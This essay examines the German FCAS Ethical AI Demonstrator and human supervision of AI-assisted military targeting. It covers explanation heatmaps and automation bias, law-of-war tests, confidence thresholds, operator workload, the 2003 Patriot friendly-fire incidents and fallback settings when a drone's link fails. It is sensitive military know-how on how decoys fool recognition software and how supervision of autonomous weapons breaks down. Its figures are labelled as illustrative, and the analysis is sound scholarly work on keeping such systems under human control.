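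The heatmap only approximates why the software chose its label, and it doesn't show what the vehicle actually is. A dummy with convincing missile tubes would produce much the same heatmap as a real launcher, and so would a launcher belonging to the operator's own side. The designers raise part of this problem in their April 2021 slides, also titled *FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator* (FCAS Forum, 2021), where they ask whether the most significant features cause the result or merely correlate with it. Hiding patches can show which ones change the score, but not whether the features in them are a sound reason to call something a launcher.

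### Reflective assistance and meaningful authorization

Koch distinguishes software that produces a picture of the battle from software that helps people question it, which he calls "reflective assistance". He defines truth as agreement between a person's awareness and the actual situation, and reflective assistance is meant to help that person judge whether the two agree. Koch and Grohs sum up its purpose as checking whether the picture is reliable, plausible and intact. Koch writes that it may not be, because sensors can malfunction, algorithms can show objects that don't exist or miss ones that do, and an enemy can feed in false data.

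Koch calls the intended result "meaningful authorization", by which he means a balanced and conscious human decision about using a weapon. He considers this especially urgent with deep learning, because users can't see how such software reaches its results. He wants the operator to be able to ask the system for all the technical information relevant to the decision.

Two features of the design fit poorly with these aims. The confirmation dialogue is optional, so an operator in a hurry can skip the evidence meant to make her decision meaningful. Koch also expects the dialogue to identify an object as hostile with less ambiguity, but when the evidence is ambiguous, a good dialogue should leave the operator less certain than before.

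One alternative is to involve a person only when the software is uncertain. FCAS Forum's *AG Technical Responsibility Meeting Protocol* (2022) records the question of how a system can meaningfully hand over to humans when in doubt, but gives no answer. A low confidence score could trigger the handover, but a good decoy may get a high score. The same minutes note that clever concealment can deceive recognition software.

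Those minutes also compare the task with medical triage, where people make life-and-death decisions with the help of AI and the law covers them. The comparison supports the idea that people can use software responsibly when making grave decisions. It is weaker as an argument about reliability, because a doctor can normally examine the patient again and doesn't have to allow for disguise.

The demonstrator also does not include authorisation in the sense used here. In the April 2021 mock-up, the buttons were "Engage", "Ignore" and "Review". A payload operator who pressed "Engage" would have identified a vehicle, designated it and approved an attack in one step. By October the designers had changed the buttons to "Confirm", "Reject" and "Investigate", which was an improvement because it separated judging the vehicle from attacking it. But in the working version, as Osswald and colleagues describe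 it, nobody then decides whether and how to attack. No mission commander weighs a missile against jamming or considers who else is nearby. The demonstrator can make a confirmation better informed, which is one of the requirements for authorisation.

Koch's wording on designation is ambiguous. He apparently means that the project should also examine manual designation, because leaving the task to AI alone could seem unethical. Including manual designation would bring the demonstrator closer to a full authorisation.

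Separating the two decisions is risky because a mission commander who receives only the word "confirmed" can't know whether the payload operator compared several sensors or glanced at a label. At the FCAS Forum's meeting in March 2023, participants asked who is responsible when a human in the loop makes a mistake. The forum's *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility Minutes of the meeting* (2023) records the answer that there would be an investigation, since the failure could lie anywhere in the chain of command. Investigators would need a record of what each person saw before deciding. The commander could use the same information before he authorises the attack.

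### Explanations that persuade too well

An explanation can also make a wrong label more convincing. If a heatmap highlights pipes on a construction vehicle as "missile tubes", an operator who might have hesitated over the plain image has a reason to accept the label. The explanation would then increase automation bias.

The table continues the worked example from the start of this section, again with invented percentages.

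| Operator's behaviour | Correct flags confirmed | False flags confirmed | Share of confirmed vehicles that are air defence vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms every flag | 100% | 100% | 27% |
| Checks flags without explanations | 95% | 20% | 64% |
| Explanations help her notice errors | 95% | 10% | 78% |
| Explanations make her more trusting | 99% | 40% | 48% |

In the last row, more than half of the vehicles she confirms are not air defence vehicles, although she misses almost none of the real ones and may well feel surer of her decisions. Among the interfaces that involve any checking, this one would score best in a trial that measured only how many launchers she found or whether she trusted the software.

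Koch proposes reflective assistance so that soldiers do not confirm recommendations simply because they trust the system. The participants in the October 2021 meeting also expected operators to be thoroughly trained in what the percentages mean. Both intentions are sensible, but the proposed remedy consists largely of explanations, and it is disputed whether explanations reduce unthinking trust or increase it. Neither Koch nor Osswald and colleagues report an experiment that tests this. The whaling-ship heatmap in the white paper by HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB was only an illustration.

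According to the 2022 minutes, operators want the system to relieve them of as much work as possible and want to trust that the software works and is certified. This may differ from what Koch wants for them. An operator with that attitude has little reason to open an optional dialogue.

Some critics doubt the whole approach. The military ethics essay *meaningful human control and complex human machine assemblages* asks whether real control can involve "more than just pressing a green or red button at the last second", and treats talk of "responsible AI" as evasion. The demonstrator is a partial answer to this criticism, because the operator can inspect evidence and has a third button for further investigation. To answer it fully, the designers would have to show that operators use these options under pressure and make better decisions as a result.

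### What a user test would have to measure

The interface collects users' reactions, but Osswald and colleagues report no results from them. They don't say how many people used it, how often users confirmed a wrong label or how long they took. The scores of 62% to 83% come from a mock-up and are not test results. The 2023 paper also gives no error rate for the recognition software on the simulated video, and an error rate there would be weak evidence of how well the software works on real footage.

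In October 2021, the FCAS Forum's members rightly asked whether the tool would improve an operator's work, whether it would reduce the error rate and whether it would create new errors. They also asked what exactly the ethical challenge in the scenario was.

Koch's comparison with and without AI would help to answer the first two questions, but it could not isolate the effect of explanations. That would require a third group of users who see the labels without the heatmaps. The test would also have to include wrong labels, and the researchers would have to count how often each group accepts them. It should include decoys and friendly launchers, because their heatmaps may look entirely convincing. It should also set a realistic time limit, since users who can study every image for as long as they like may behave differently from a crew under threat.

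Until someone publishes such results, the demonstrator is evidence that engineers can put an explanation beside a label and let an operator refuse or ask for more. It does not show whether she makes fewer mistakes as a result. Nor does it show whether she could use the full dialogue Koch designed in the time available, because the 2023 paper has a simpler version.

### Later work

Koch and Grohs date version 1.0 of the demonstrator to October 2022 and version 2.0 to March 2023. They also present a proposed extension, the Aerial Combat Cloud User Experience Demonstrator. It would become part of an FCAS prototyping laboratory and gather feedback from the German Air Force, which could supply some of the missing evidence if it included measured errors as well as opinions.

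The work remains relevant after the end of the joint fighter because the network linking aircraft and drones is due to continue, according to AFP's *France, Germany abandon joint fighter jet project*. Anyone who sends target reports through that network will still have to decide what evidence to include.

Fraunhofer's *Future Air Combat Technologies (FACT)* describes related research of the same name, which continues earlier work on air combat systems and aims to build in "ethical and legal compliance by design". The description calls for effective human control and a traceable evaluation of automated functions, but doesn't name the demonstrator or give any test results.

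## Which legal tests software can check

In Koch's design for the demonstrator, before the payload operator confirms a target, software checks it against the rules of engagement. Those rules can be stricter than the law of war but can't permit anything that law forbids. The checks that software can usefully make therefore depend on what the law requires of an attack.

### The tests an attack must pass

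The main treaty is *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Germany, France, Spain and Britain have joined it, but the United States has not. Many of its rules are also customary law, which binds states even if they have not joined the treaty. These rules include the definition of an object that a force may attack, according to *Definition of military objectives*, an entry in a guide to humanitarian law.

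A commander who is considering a missile strike has to apply these rules:

- Distinction: he may direct the attack only against combatants and military objectives, not against civilians or civilian objects (Articles 48, 51 and 52).
- Military objective: an object qualifies only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it must also offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time" (Article 52(2)).
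- Doubt: he must treat a person as a civilian if that person's status is in doubt (Article 50(1)). If he doubts whether a normally civilian object is serving military action, he must presume that it is not (Article 52(3)).
- Proportionality: he must not attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage (Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii)).
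- Precautions: he must do everything feasible to verify the target and choose means that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. He must also call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive (Article 57).

Correctly identifying a target is therefore not enough. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains in its casebook that an attack's incidental effect on civilians still matters even when the target is lawful.

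Courts judge a commander by what he could reasonably have expected, not by the result. Trabucco and Larsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, cite the Yugoslavia tribunal's test in the Galić case, which was whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

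The choice between a missile and a jammer has legal consequences too. Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". Jamming a radar for 15 minutes probably isn't an attack, so most of these tests would not apply to it. The commander would still have to take constant care to spare civilians, as Article 57(1) requires in all military operations.

### A radar, a supply lorry and a power station

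A fire-control radar on an army vehicle is military by nature. Destroying it normally offers a definite military advantage because the battery needs it to guide missiles, but destroying one that is already wrecked offers none. Once the payload operator has correctly identified a working enemy radar, little of the definition of a military objective remains to check. The commander still has to consider whether civilians are nearby, for example in a neighbouring farmhouse.

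The enemy may lawfully make identification difficult. Article 37 of the protocol permits camouflage and decoys, but forbids combatants to kill, injure or capture an adversary by pretending to be civilians. A dummy launcher is therefore lawful, but a crew that disguised its launcher as a civilian lorry to shoot down an aircraft would probably break the law. The attacker still has a duty to verify the target in either case.

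A supply lorry is harder to classify. An army's own lorry bringing missiles to the battery is a military objective, but a haulage company's lorry becomes one only if it is carrying the missiles (its use) or the enemy intends it to carry them (its purpose). A picture of a closed lorry shows neither. Without other evidence, the commander has to presume that a normally civilian lorry is not serving the battery, so he was right to spare the two unidentified lorries in the hypothetical mission. A civilian driver also keeps his protection unless he is taking a direct part in the hostilities.

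As worded, the presumption in Article 52(3) covers doubt about how someone is using a civilian object. It applies less clearly when the operator can't tell whether she is looking at a missile launcher or a construction vehicle. In that case the duty to do everything feasible to verify the target matters more.

A power station that supplies both a radar and a town is what lawyers call a dual-use object, although the protocol does not contain the term. The station is a lawful target only if its electricity contributes effectively to military action and cutting the supply offers a definite advantage. Both conditions are doubtful if the radar has its own generator, as mobile radars usually do, because a strike could then black out the town and leave the radar working.

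If the station qualifies, the commander has to weigh the harm to the town. Under the protocol, this harm means deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects, so a dark street does not count in itself. But if he can foresee that hospital patients will die when emergency power runs out, those deaths are part of the expected harm. Lawyers disagree about how remote a consequence he must consider.

If destroying a single transformer that feeds the radar would bring a similar advantage with less harm, Article 57(3) requires the commander to choose the transformer. The commander might also strike the radar itself. The electricity relay station in the demonstrator's scenario raises the same issue, but the operator in the exercise isn't asked to judge whether the station is a lawful target.

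Article 56 prohibits, with narrow exceptions, attacks on dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, or on military objectives near them, if the attacks could release dangerous forces and cause severe civilian losses. The prohibition also covers defences installed solely to protect such a site, provided that they are used for nothing else and their weapons can only repel attacks. It could therefore be illegal to attack an enemy launcher beside a nuclear power station even if the operator has identified the launcher correctly.

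### The review of new weapons

A commander applies these tests before each attack. Article 36 applies much earlier, when a state studies, develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare. It requires the state to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances".

That wording allows a conditional answer. Reviewers could find an armed carrier that chooses which radars to attack lawful on an uninhabited coast but unlawful over a town. The lawyer Tassilo Singer reads the article this way in Färber, Singer and colleagues' *Künstlich-intelligente Maschinen* (2022). He would assess recognition software separately for each use, such as telling combat vehicles from other vehicles. Such a review limits where a commander may use the weapon but can't establish whether a particular attack is proportionate.

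It is unclear whether the duty covers an unarmed carrier that only produces target lists. Trabucco and Larsen report that there is no global consensus on reviewing decision-support software. They discuss a proposal by the legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska, who has four criteria:

- whether the software could make it harder for a state to comply with the law
- whether it is integral to military decisions
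- whether it provides intelligence that people can act on
- whether its users intend it to have direct or indirect effects on the battlefield, and it can do so

The carrier whose list went straight to the artillery meets all four. Trabucco and Larsen reply that procurement already includes extensive testing that can address many of Klonowska's concerns, but they concede that software that does not undergo a weapons review may receive less legal scrutiny. A procurement test shows whether a product does what the buyer specified, so it can replace a legal review only if the buyer specified the legal requirements. For the target list, these would include a limit on how often the software lists civilian vehicles and enough evidence for the officer to notice when it does.

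### Which rules fit into software

Drawing on comments by Singer, Koch argues that engineers can turn some legal rules into software but not others. He expects them to be able to translate a large share of the rule-like orders for carrying out a mission. A no-fly zone is a simple example, because software only has to compare a position with a boundary. Another is a minimum probability that a target must reach before the system may attack automatically. Proportionality is his example of a principle that engineers can't translate, because someone has to weigh one value against another.

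Real orders often combine both kinds of rule. The discussion of doctrine used an invented order that let a mission commander attack fire-control radars under certain conditions. The table breaks that order into its parts, and the last row adds the legal duty of proportionality.

| Condition | What software can do | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the marked area | Compare the estimated position with the boundary | Whether the position is accurate enough |
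| Before four o'clock | Check the time | Whether the plan has changed |
| A fire-control radar | Compare the score with a minimum | Whether something about this vehicle gives reason for doubt |
| The enemy's | Compare the position with reports of friendly units | Whether those reports are complete |
| No civilians nearby | Mark the people and civilian vehicles it detects | Whether others are indoors or under trees |
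| Harm not excessive | Estimate the blast area and who might be in it | Whether the harm is excessive for this advantage |

Even the easiest checks depend on correct data. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The United States said its databases of places not to attack still listed the embassy at its old address, but China rejected this explanation. If the explanation is true, software that checked targets perfectly against those databases would have allowed the attack.

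Recognition software can help with part of distinction. Singer notes that the law obliges the parties to a conflict to distinguish between military and civilian objects, but doesn't require a human to do it. He thinks current models can tell a tank from a civilian car, but doubts that they can judge "purpose" and "use", because this requires understanding context and there is no suitable training data. By that reasoning, software can help most with the radar, less with the supply lorry and least with the power station.

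Proportionality is difficult to check because a target's military value depends on the situation. Software could easily apply a rule that accepts up to three civilian deaths for each radar, but a fixed ratio would ignore that the same radar matters far more when a strike group has to pass it tonight than when nobody plans to fly there for a month. If the ratio varied, someone would still have to decide how much the radar was worth in each situation. Singer also rejects putting numbers on human lives, citing a judgment of Germany's Constitutional Court. That judgment concerned shooting down hijacked airliners, not attacks in war, so it supports his general principle more than a rule for carriers.

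Koch proposes starting with assistants that handle the simple part of the rules and let users look up the reasons for each result. He thinks such software could take over more as operators come to trust it, although he sees no technical solution for decisions about values. In the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI-based Defense Systems* (2021), he had suggested controlling learned software with model-based reasoning, an arrangement he calls "AI in the Box". For example, a recognition network might propose a target, and a simple program that engineers can fully test would block any attack outside the marked area. This is a sound use of coded rules because a fault in the network can't change that area.

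Koch writes that fully automated weapons or jammers on uncrewed aircraft may be justifiable, even necessary, in certain situations. Singer argues instead that because software can't apply every legal rule, the law forbids weapons that people have no means of controlling, whatever the situation. He would accept having a person on the loop. His premise implies that a person has to judge proportionality at some point, but not that being able to press a stop button is enough, since the supervisor may never have considered the harm to civilians.

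### What a 98% threshold accepts

Armed forces already put numbers on uncertainty. Koch cites military reporting procedures in which "possibly" means less than 30%, "likely" means 30 to 90% and "probable" means more than 90%. These bands are too wide to use in deciding whether to attack. A vehicle reported as "likely" to be a launcher could be something else in up to seven cases out of ten, and the error rate for "probable" could be anywhere from zero to almost one in ten.

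A precise minimum score can be used to block attacks on vehicles that score lower, leaving a person to decide about the rest, or to let software attack every vehicle that scores higher. Koch's example is closer to the second use, because he describes a threshold below which the system cannot attack automatically. He then objects to his own example because such a number might imply that attacking two civilians in 100 attacks is acceptable.

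Suppose the minimum is 98%. Suppose too that the scores are calibrated for the area, so that vehicles with a score of 98% really are enemy launchers 98% of the time. This is generous, because ordinary recognition scores don't cover whose launcher it is. If p₁ to p₁₀₀ are the scores of 100 vehicles that the software attacks, the expected number of wrong identifications is

(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − p₁₀₀) ≤ 100 × 0.02 = 2.

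The expected number of mistakes in 100 attacks is 2 if every vehicle scores 98%, and 0.5 if the scores average 99.5%. The actual number can be higher or lower. If every vehicle scores 98% and errors are independent, there is a 13% chance of no mistakes in 100 attacks and a 32% chance of three or more.

The number of mistakes does not show how many civilians would die. A missile that hits an unattended decoy may kill nobody, while one that hits a bus could kill dozens. A strike on a correctly identified launcher can also kill civilians close to it.

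The error rate therefore can't determine whether an attack is proportionate. Two launchers may both score 98% when one is on an empty headland and the other is beside a school during lessons. The commander has to compare the expected harm with the expected advantage in each case, and the score measures neither. He also can't excuse the two mistakes in advance because the other 98 strikes would be useful. Additional Protocol I requires him to weigh incidental harm against the advantage of the particular attack, and the people on the bus would not be incidental victims, because the missile would have been aimed at them by mistake. A court would instead ask whether he had done enough to verify the target.

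The error rate also can't show whether doubt remains about a particular target. Suppose all 100 vehicles score 98%, but 90 are in the open and 10 are under tarpaulins. The software might make, on average, 0.5 mistakes among the vehicles in the open and 1.5 among the covered ones. The total is still 2, so the scores are calibrated overall, but the error rate for covered vehicles is 15%. An operator who can see the tarpaulin has a reason for doubt that the score does not reflect.

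Whether she has done everything feasible to verify the target also depends on what else she could do. If a second carrier could look under the edge of the tarpaulin within two minutes and no aircraft is in danger, a force that attacks at once has not done everything feasible. If the launcher is about to fire at a crewed aircraft, waiting two minutes may not be feasible, even though the score could be 98% in both situations.

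### People misidentify targets too

Koch's worry also applies to human decisions. Every air commander knows that some crews will attack the wrong vehicle, even if nobody writes down an expected rate. If operators given the same images and time were wrong about 5 targets in 100, replacing the software with their judgement would lead to more mistaken attacks. Trabucco and Larsen point out that people make mistakes under stress and fatigue, which don't affect software.

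The law also tolerates some honest mistakes. Trabucco and Larsen cite the Nuremberg case of General Lothar Rendulic. The judges did not consider his destructive actions criminal because he had acted on his judgement and the information he had at the time. Singer argues that the duty to take precautions might require a force to use AI, where reasonable, if it demonstrably identified targets better or spared more civilians. One of his examples is software that can call off an attack faster than a person.

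These points show that a known error rate does not make a weapon unlawful. But a high score is not permission to attack, because even a human operator with a good record must look again when she can and hold back when she has reason to doubt. Past performance can also count against software. Trabucco and Larsen argue that a commander who has reasonable doubts about a system's reliability must stop using it.

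Whether software makes fewer mistakes than people is an empirical question. Singer proposes an "equivalence test" as a future legal requirement. Examiners would use simulations that include borderline cases and clear violations to check whether decisions made with AI are equivalent to those that people make alone. If "equivalent" means identical, software would pass if it repeated human mistakes and could fail if it avoided them. Examiners should instead compare both sets of decisions with what was actually in the scene.

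A fair comparison would need at least three groups: operators alone, software alone and operators with software. Each group would have the same sensor data and the same amount of time, and could ask for another look or decline to attack. The examiners would have to compare mistaken attacks at the same rate of launchers found, because a group can avoid mistakes by attacking almost nothing. They would also need to record who would have died in each mistaken attack. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a 2% error rate from a 4% error rate takes about 1,140 attack decisions in each group. Neither Singer nor Koch reports results from such a test.

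The examiners know the right answer when they test identification, because they placed the vehicles. They have no known right answer for proportionality, but they could ask a panel of experienced commanders and lawyers to judge the same attacks, and count how often the software's recommendation fell outside the range of the panel's answers. This would expose recommendations that no reasonable commander would follow, but it couldn't show which answer was right where the panel disagreed.

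## When supervision works: time, workload, trust and lost links

Tests comparing operators with software can use the same images and time limit for both. In flight, a payload operator may be busy with another carrier when the important image arrives, or the link may fail before she can answer. An operator with an excellent test score can therefore still let a mistaken attack go ahead.

### Four conditions for effective supervision

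Supervision is effective if the person responsible can stop a mistaken attack. She needs enough time to look, an understanding of the situation, the ability to disagree with the software and a working link to the carrier. To be able to disagree, she needs evidence other than the software's label and superiors who accept a refusal, as well as a "reject" button.

If designers neglect the supervisor's need for time and understanding, she can also be left with the blame. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) write that a decision becomes impossible when the person has too little time or information to make it. They compare this to a car that unexpectedly hands full control to its driver in difficult motorway traffic, which makes the driver the scapegoat for a design fault.

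All four conditions have to hold at once. Suppose a carrier is about to attack the wrong vehicle and will go ahead unless its supervisor stops it. If each condition holds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that she stops the attack is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 66%.

About one mistaken attack in three would go ahead. Fewer would if the carrier needed the supervisor's approval, because it would then hold its fire when she had no time or no link. A mistaken attack would go ahead only if she had time and a link but misunderstood the situation or failed to disagree. The chance of that is 0.9 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about 15%. These percentages are illustrative, and the 15% assumes she never approves an attack just to clear her screen.

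### How many carriers one person can handle

Researchers who study teams of people and robots estimate how many vehicles one person can handle with a measure they call fan-out. It depends on two quantities. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it before she can leave it alone again:

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1.

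Suppose a carrier can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention. While it works alone, the operator can deal with three others, so the fan-out is 60 ÷ 20 + 1 = 4. All the numbers in this calculation are illustrative.

Now suppose each interaction also involves 20 seconds of waiting, perhaps because the image arrives slowly. The fan-out falls to 60 ÷ (20 + 20) + 1 = 2.5, so in practice she can handle two carriers. The slow link has halved the number she can supervise, although each carrier flies as well as before.

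Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the carriers need attention in turn. Near a missile battery, several may detect something at the same moment. If all four carriers in the first example need their supervisor at once, the last one waits a minute, and the vehicle it has found may have driven off by then. Neglect time also varies with the task. A carrier flying along an empty coast may need no attention for several minutes, but one following a lorry into a village may need it constantly, which would bring its neglect time close to zero and the fan-out close to 1.

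Some trials have given one person far more vehicles. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating the supervision of aircraft teams and other engineering work, describes CODE, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA in which one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft. Military drones have normally needed at least one operator each. The paper also cites field studies by Adams and colleagues (2023), in which one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds. That person's measured workload repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload. The studies are therefore evidence that one person can be put in charge of 100 robots, but not that one person can supervise that many well enough to catch their mistakes.

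A simulator can show more precisely where a commander's attention goes. *Eyes on the Mission* (2026) describes a simulation in which a human mission commander must protect a convoy from missiles. Three drones search for short-, medium- and long-range missiles, and the commander coordinates with a strike team to destroy them. If a drone takes more than 30 seconds to identify a threat, the commander can open a separate display and help. This is close to commanding a suppression mission, but each drone has its own computer-simulated operator. The commander therefore supervises three operators, which is easier than directing three drones alone.

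### Thirteen objects in three minutes

Fan-out counts remote carriers, but an operator's workload also depends on what the carriers find. In the earlier worked example, the camera software flagged about 13 of the 200 vehicles in the search area. If the payload operator needs 20 seconds to examine each one, she needs 4 minutes and 20 seconds for all 13. If the strike group arrives in three minutes, she can examine only nine. These numbers are illustrative too.

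About 27% of the flagged objects were air defence vehicles. If she examines them in random order, the four she never reaches will include, on average, about one air defence vehicle. At five seconds each, the pace a participant in the FCAS Forum considered usual, she would finish in 65 seconds but could check very little.

A better solution is to let software set the order in which she examines the objects. On average, about three of the 13 flagged objects also had a matching radar signal. If she examines those three first and then six of the others, she still leaves out four. Only about 7% of the flagged objects without a signal were air defence vehicles, so those four will include about 0.3 real ones on average instead of 1.1. The drawback is that the software now determines which objects go unexamined. This is acceptable if unexamined objects are not approved for attack, but the strike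 group must not assume they are harmless.

A second payload operator would also solve the problem, since two people could examine all 13 objects in a little over two minutes. However, air forces want carriers partly because they have too few trained people.

### What the F-22 and MQ-20 flights tested

Interaction time depends heavily on the operator's interface. In two American demonstrations, the pilot of an F-22 fighter directed an MQ-20 drone from the cockpit. In the first, over Nevada on 21 October 2025, the pilot used a tablet, according to General Atomics' *GA-ASI Lockheed Martin and L3Harris Collaborate on Crewed-Uncrewed Teaming Flight Test* (2025), and new radios in both aircraft carried the commands. Lockheed Martin (2025), which makes the F-22, praised the "simple and intuitive interfaces" that let the pilot of a single-seat aircraft command drones.

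That is a manufacturer's description of its own work, and a senior manager at its partner company was less enthusiastic. SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots* reports that General Atomics' vice president for advanced programmes has admitted how hard it is to manage a tablet while flying a jet and operating its weapons. John Clark, who then headed Lockheed Martin's advanced projects division, had said the tablet was possibly the fastest way to begin experimenting, but added that "it may not be the end state," according to TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*.

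For the second flight, in February 2026, the pilot used Bashi, an interface from the software company Autonodyne. Bashi is probably software that runs on a tablet, because General Atomics' *GA-ASI and U.S. Air Force Demonstrate Advanced Manned-Unmanned Teaming* (2026) mentions both a cockpit tablet and Bashi in describing a May 2026 test, in which an F-35 pilot also directed an MQ-20. It is therefore doubtful that Bashi replaced the tablet and gave the pilot more seamless control, as SlashGear writes. The F-35 was on the ground throughout the May test, so its pilot didn't have to fly while giving orders.

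The flights show that a fighter pilot can send a drone orders through a touchscreen and that the drone can carry them out. They provide almost no evidence about workload. Each pilot directed one drone, as in the YFQ-44A test of October 2026, and the companies published no response times, error counts or workload measurements. The orders were also short, such as moving a waypoint or starting a patrol. Deciding whether a lorry under a tarpaulin is a launcher would take longer and require the pilot to study an image.

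The F-22 has one seat, so the pilot would have to fly, command the mission and review the sensor images. In the hypothetical mission's two-seat fighter, two people share this work. The Air Force could test how much the second seat helps by giving crews in both kinds of cockpit one, two and then four carriers, and measuring how long each interaction takes and how many wrong labels the crews accept.

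### How often people accept wrong advice

An operator with enough time may still accept a wrong label. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and France, used advice when identifying aircraft. Each participant looked at an aircraft for 10 or 7 seconds and decided, from the shape of its wings and tail, whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, a "team member", described as either an AI or a human analyst, then recommended an answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

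People with some background in AI were the most likely to change their answers after advice from an AI. Their estimated chance of doing so was 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people become overconfident in AI when they know a little about it, then recognise its limits as they learn more.

But changing an answer can be reasonable. In five practice rounds without time pressure, participants got an average of 2.65 answers right, barely better than guessing between two options. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow an adviser that has supposedly been tested extensively. The experiment is therefore better evidence of who relies on advice than of who relies on it too much.

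Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, came closer to measuring error. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to check the AI's advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. In the trials where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjustment for differences such as age, background in AI and practice scores.

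The cadets also responded sensibly to information about how much their adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the instructions described it as extensively tested and in 4.6% when the instructions described it as still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference.

Military training may explain these results, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge they can't prove it. The civilians took part in 2022, three years before the cadets, when fewer people had used modern AI tools. The cadets were also volunteers who earned a little course credit, and none was an experienced sensor operator.

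Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that people distrust good advice more often than they accept bad advice. The 45% may be far too high. They say they counted only advice that contradicted a participant's first answer, but they report 516 trials for the cadets, close to the number expected for all easier trials with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 trials × 4 of 9 conditions ≈ 524). The count therefore seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who kept a correct answer after the AI confirmed it would count as having rejected correct advice.

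Neither experiment reproduces a carrier mission. The participants had no aircraft to fly, and nobody's life depended on their answers. The advice was also wrong about half the time, and an air force would be unlikely to buy recognition software that inaccurate. Better software could make operators less careful, because after a long run of correct labels they would have little reason to study the next one closely. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people make more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies.

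Participants also gave their own answer before they saw the advice. Many targeting displays, including the design for the German demonstrator, show the software's label on the image from the start, so the operator never forms an independent opinion. Designers could hide the label until she has made her own judgement. That would add to her interaction time, so they might have to do this only for vehicles proposed as targets.

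Kahn and colleagues measured only one kind of automation bias, following wrong advice. An operator can also fail to act because the software has not alerted her. The two unlabelled lorries in the hypothetical mission could have caused that kind of error, but the experiment does not show how often cadets would have overlooked them.

### Three Patriot incidents in 2003

Three incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq show what can happen when the conditions for supervision fail in combat. All three involved Patriot, an American air defence system that can identify and engage targets largely automatically. Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. In the third incident, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar.

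US Central Command blamed the loss of the Tornado on a faulty transponder, the device that should have identified the aircraft as friendly. According to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, the command's investigators found that the Patriot crew, who killed two allies, had fired in perceived self-defence and had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

The Defense Science Board (2005) looked beyond the transponder. According to the public summary of its classified report, Patriot had classified one of the aircraft as a missile that homes on radars and the other as a ballistic missile. The board described complex chains of failures and often had too little data to establish the exact causes, but it identified three general problems:

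- The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises.
- Air defence systems did not share enough information, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone".
- Patriot worked largely automatically, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software.

The second problem left operators with little information about the situation, and the third made them less likely to disagree with the software. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army had also spent 12 years training the officers who controlled Patriot's fire to concentrate on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied". Operators could therefore have a working veto but lack the knowledge to use it.

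Friendly aircraft also far outnumbered enemy missiles. Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles during a month in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and the board put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1. It estimated that the roughly 60 batteries in the field could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With that many observations, even a very rare misclassification was likely to happen eventually.

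These findings do not show that automation was a mistake, because the board counted eight of the nine ballistic missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. It thought that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic system, but that the system was poorly suited to skies with many friendly aircraft. It recommended more operator oversight and control in such complex conditions.

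The third incident shows the risk of relying on human judgement alone. According to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, a Patriot mistakenly tracked an American fighter, which attacked the radar in response. According to the board's summary, which doesn't name the type of aircraft, the crew mistook the battery for an enemy missile system. Carriers that search for radar signals could mislead their operators in the same way, and having a person approve every attack would not prevent the mistake unless that person also knew where friendly batteries were.

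### What a carrier does when its link fails

A supervisor can't stop an attack if the carrier doesn't receive her order, even if she has time, understands the situation and disagrees with the software. Designers and commanders therefore have to decide before take-off what the carrier will do if it loses contact, and they have four main options.

| Setting | What the carrier does | What the supervisor can still do | Main drawback |
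|---|---|---|---|
| Return | Breaks off and flies home | Nothing, but there is no attack to stop | The force loses its view of the target |
| Wait | Circles in an agreed area | Resume supervision if the link recovers | The carrier uses fuel and remains exposed |
| Continue observing | Keeps searching and stores its recordings | Review the recordings later | Mobile vehicles may have moved by then |
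| Continue an approved attack | Attacks the target that she approved | Nothing | She can't call the attack off |

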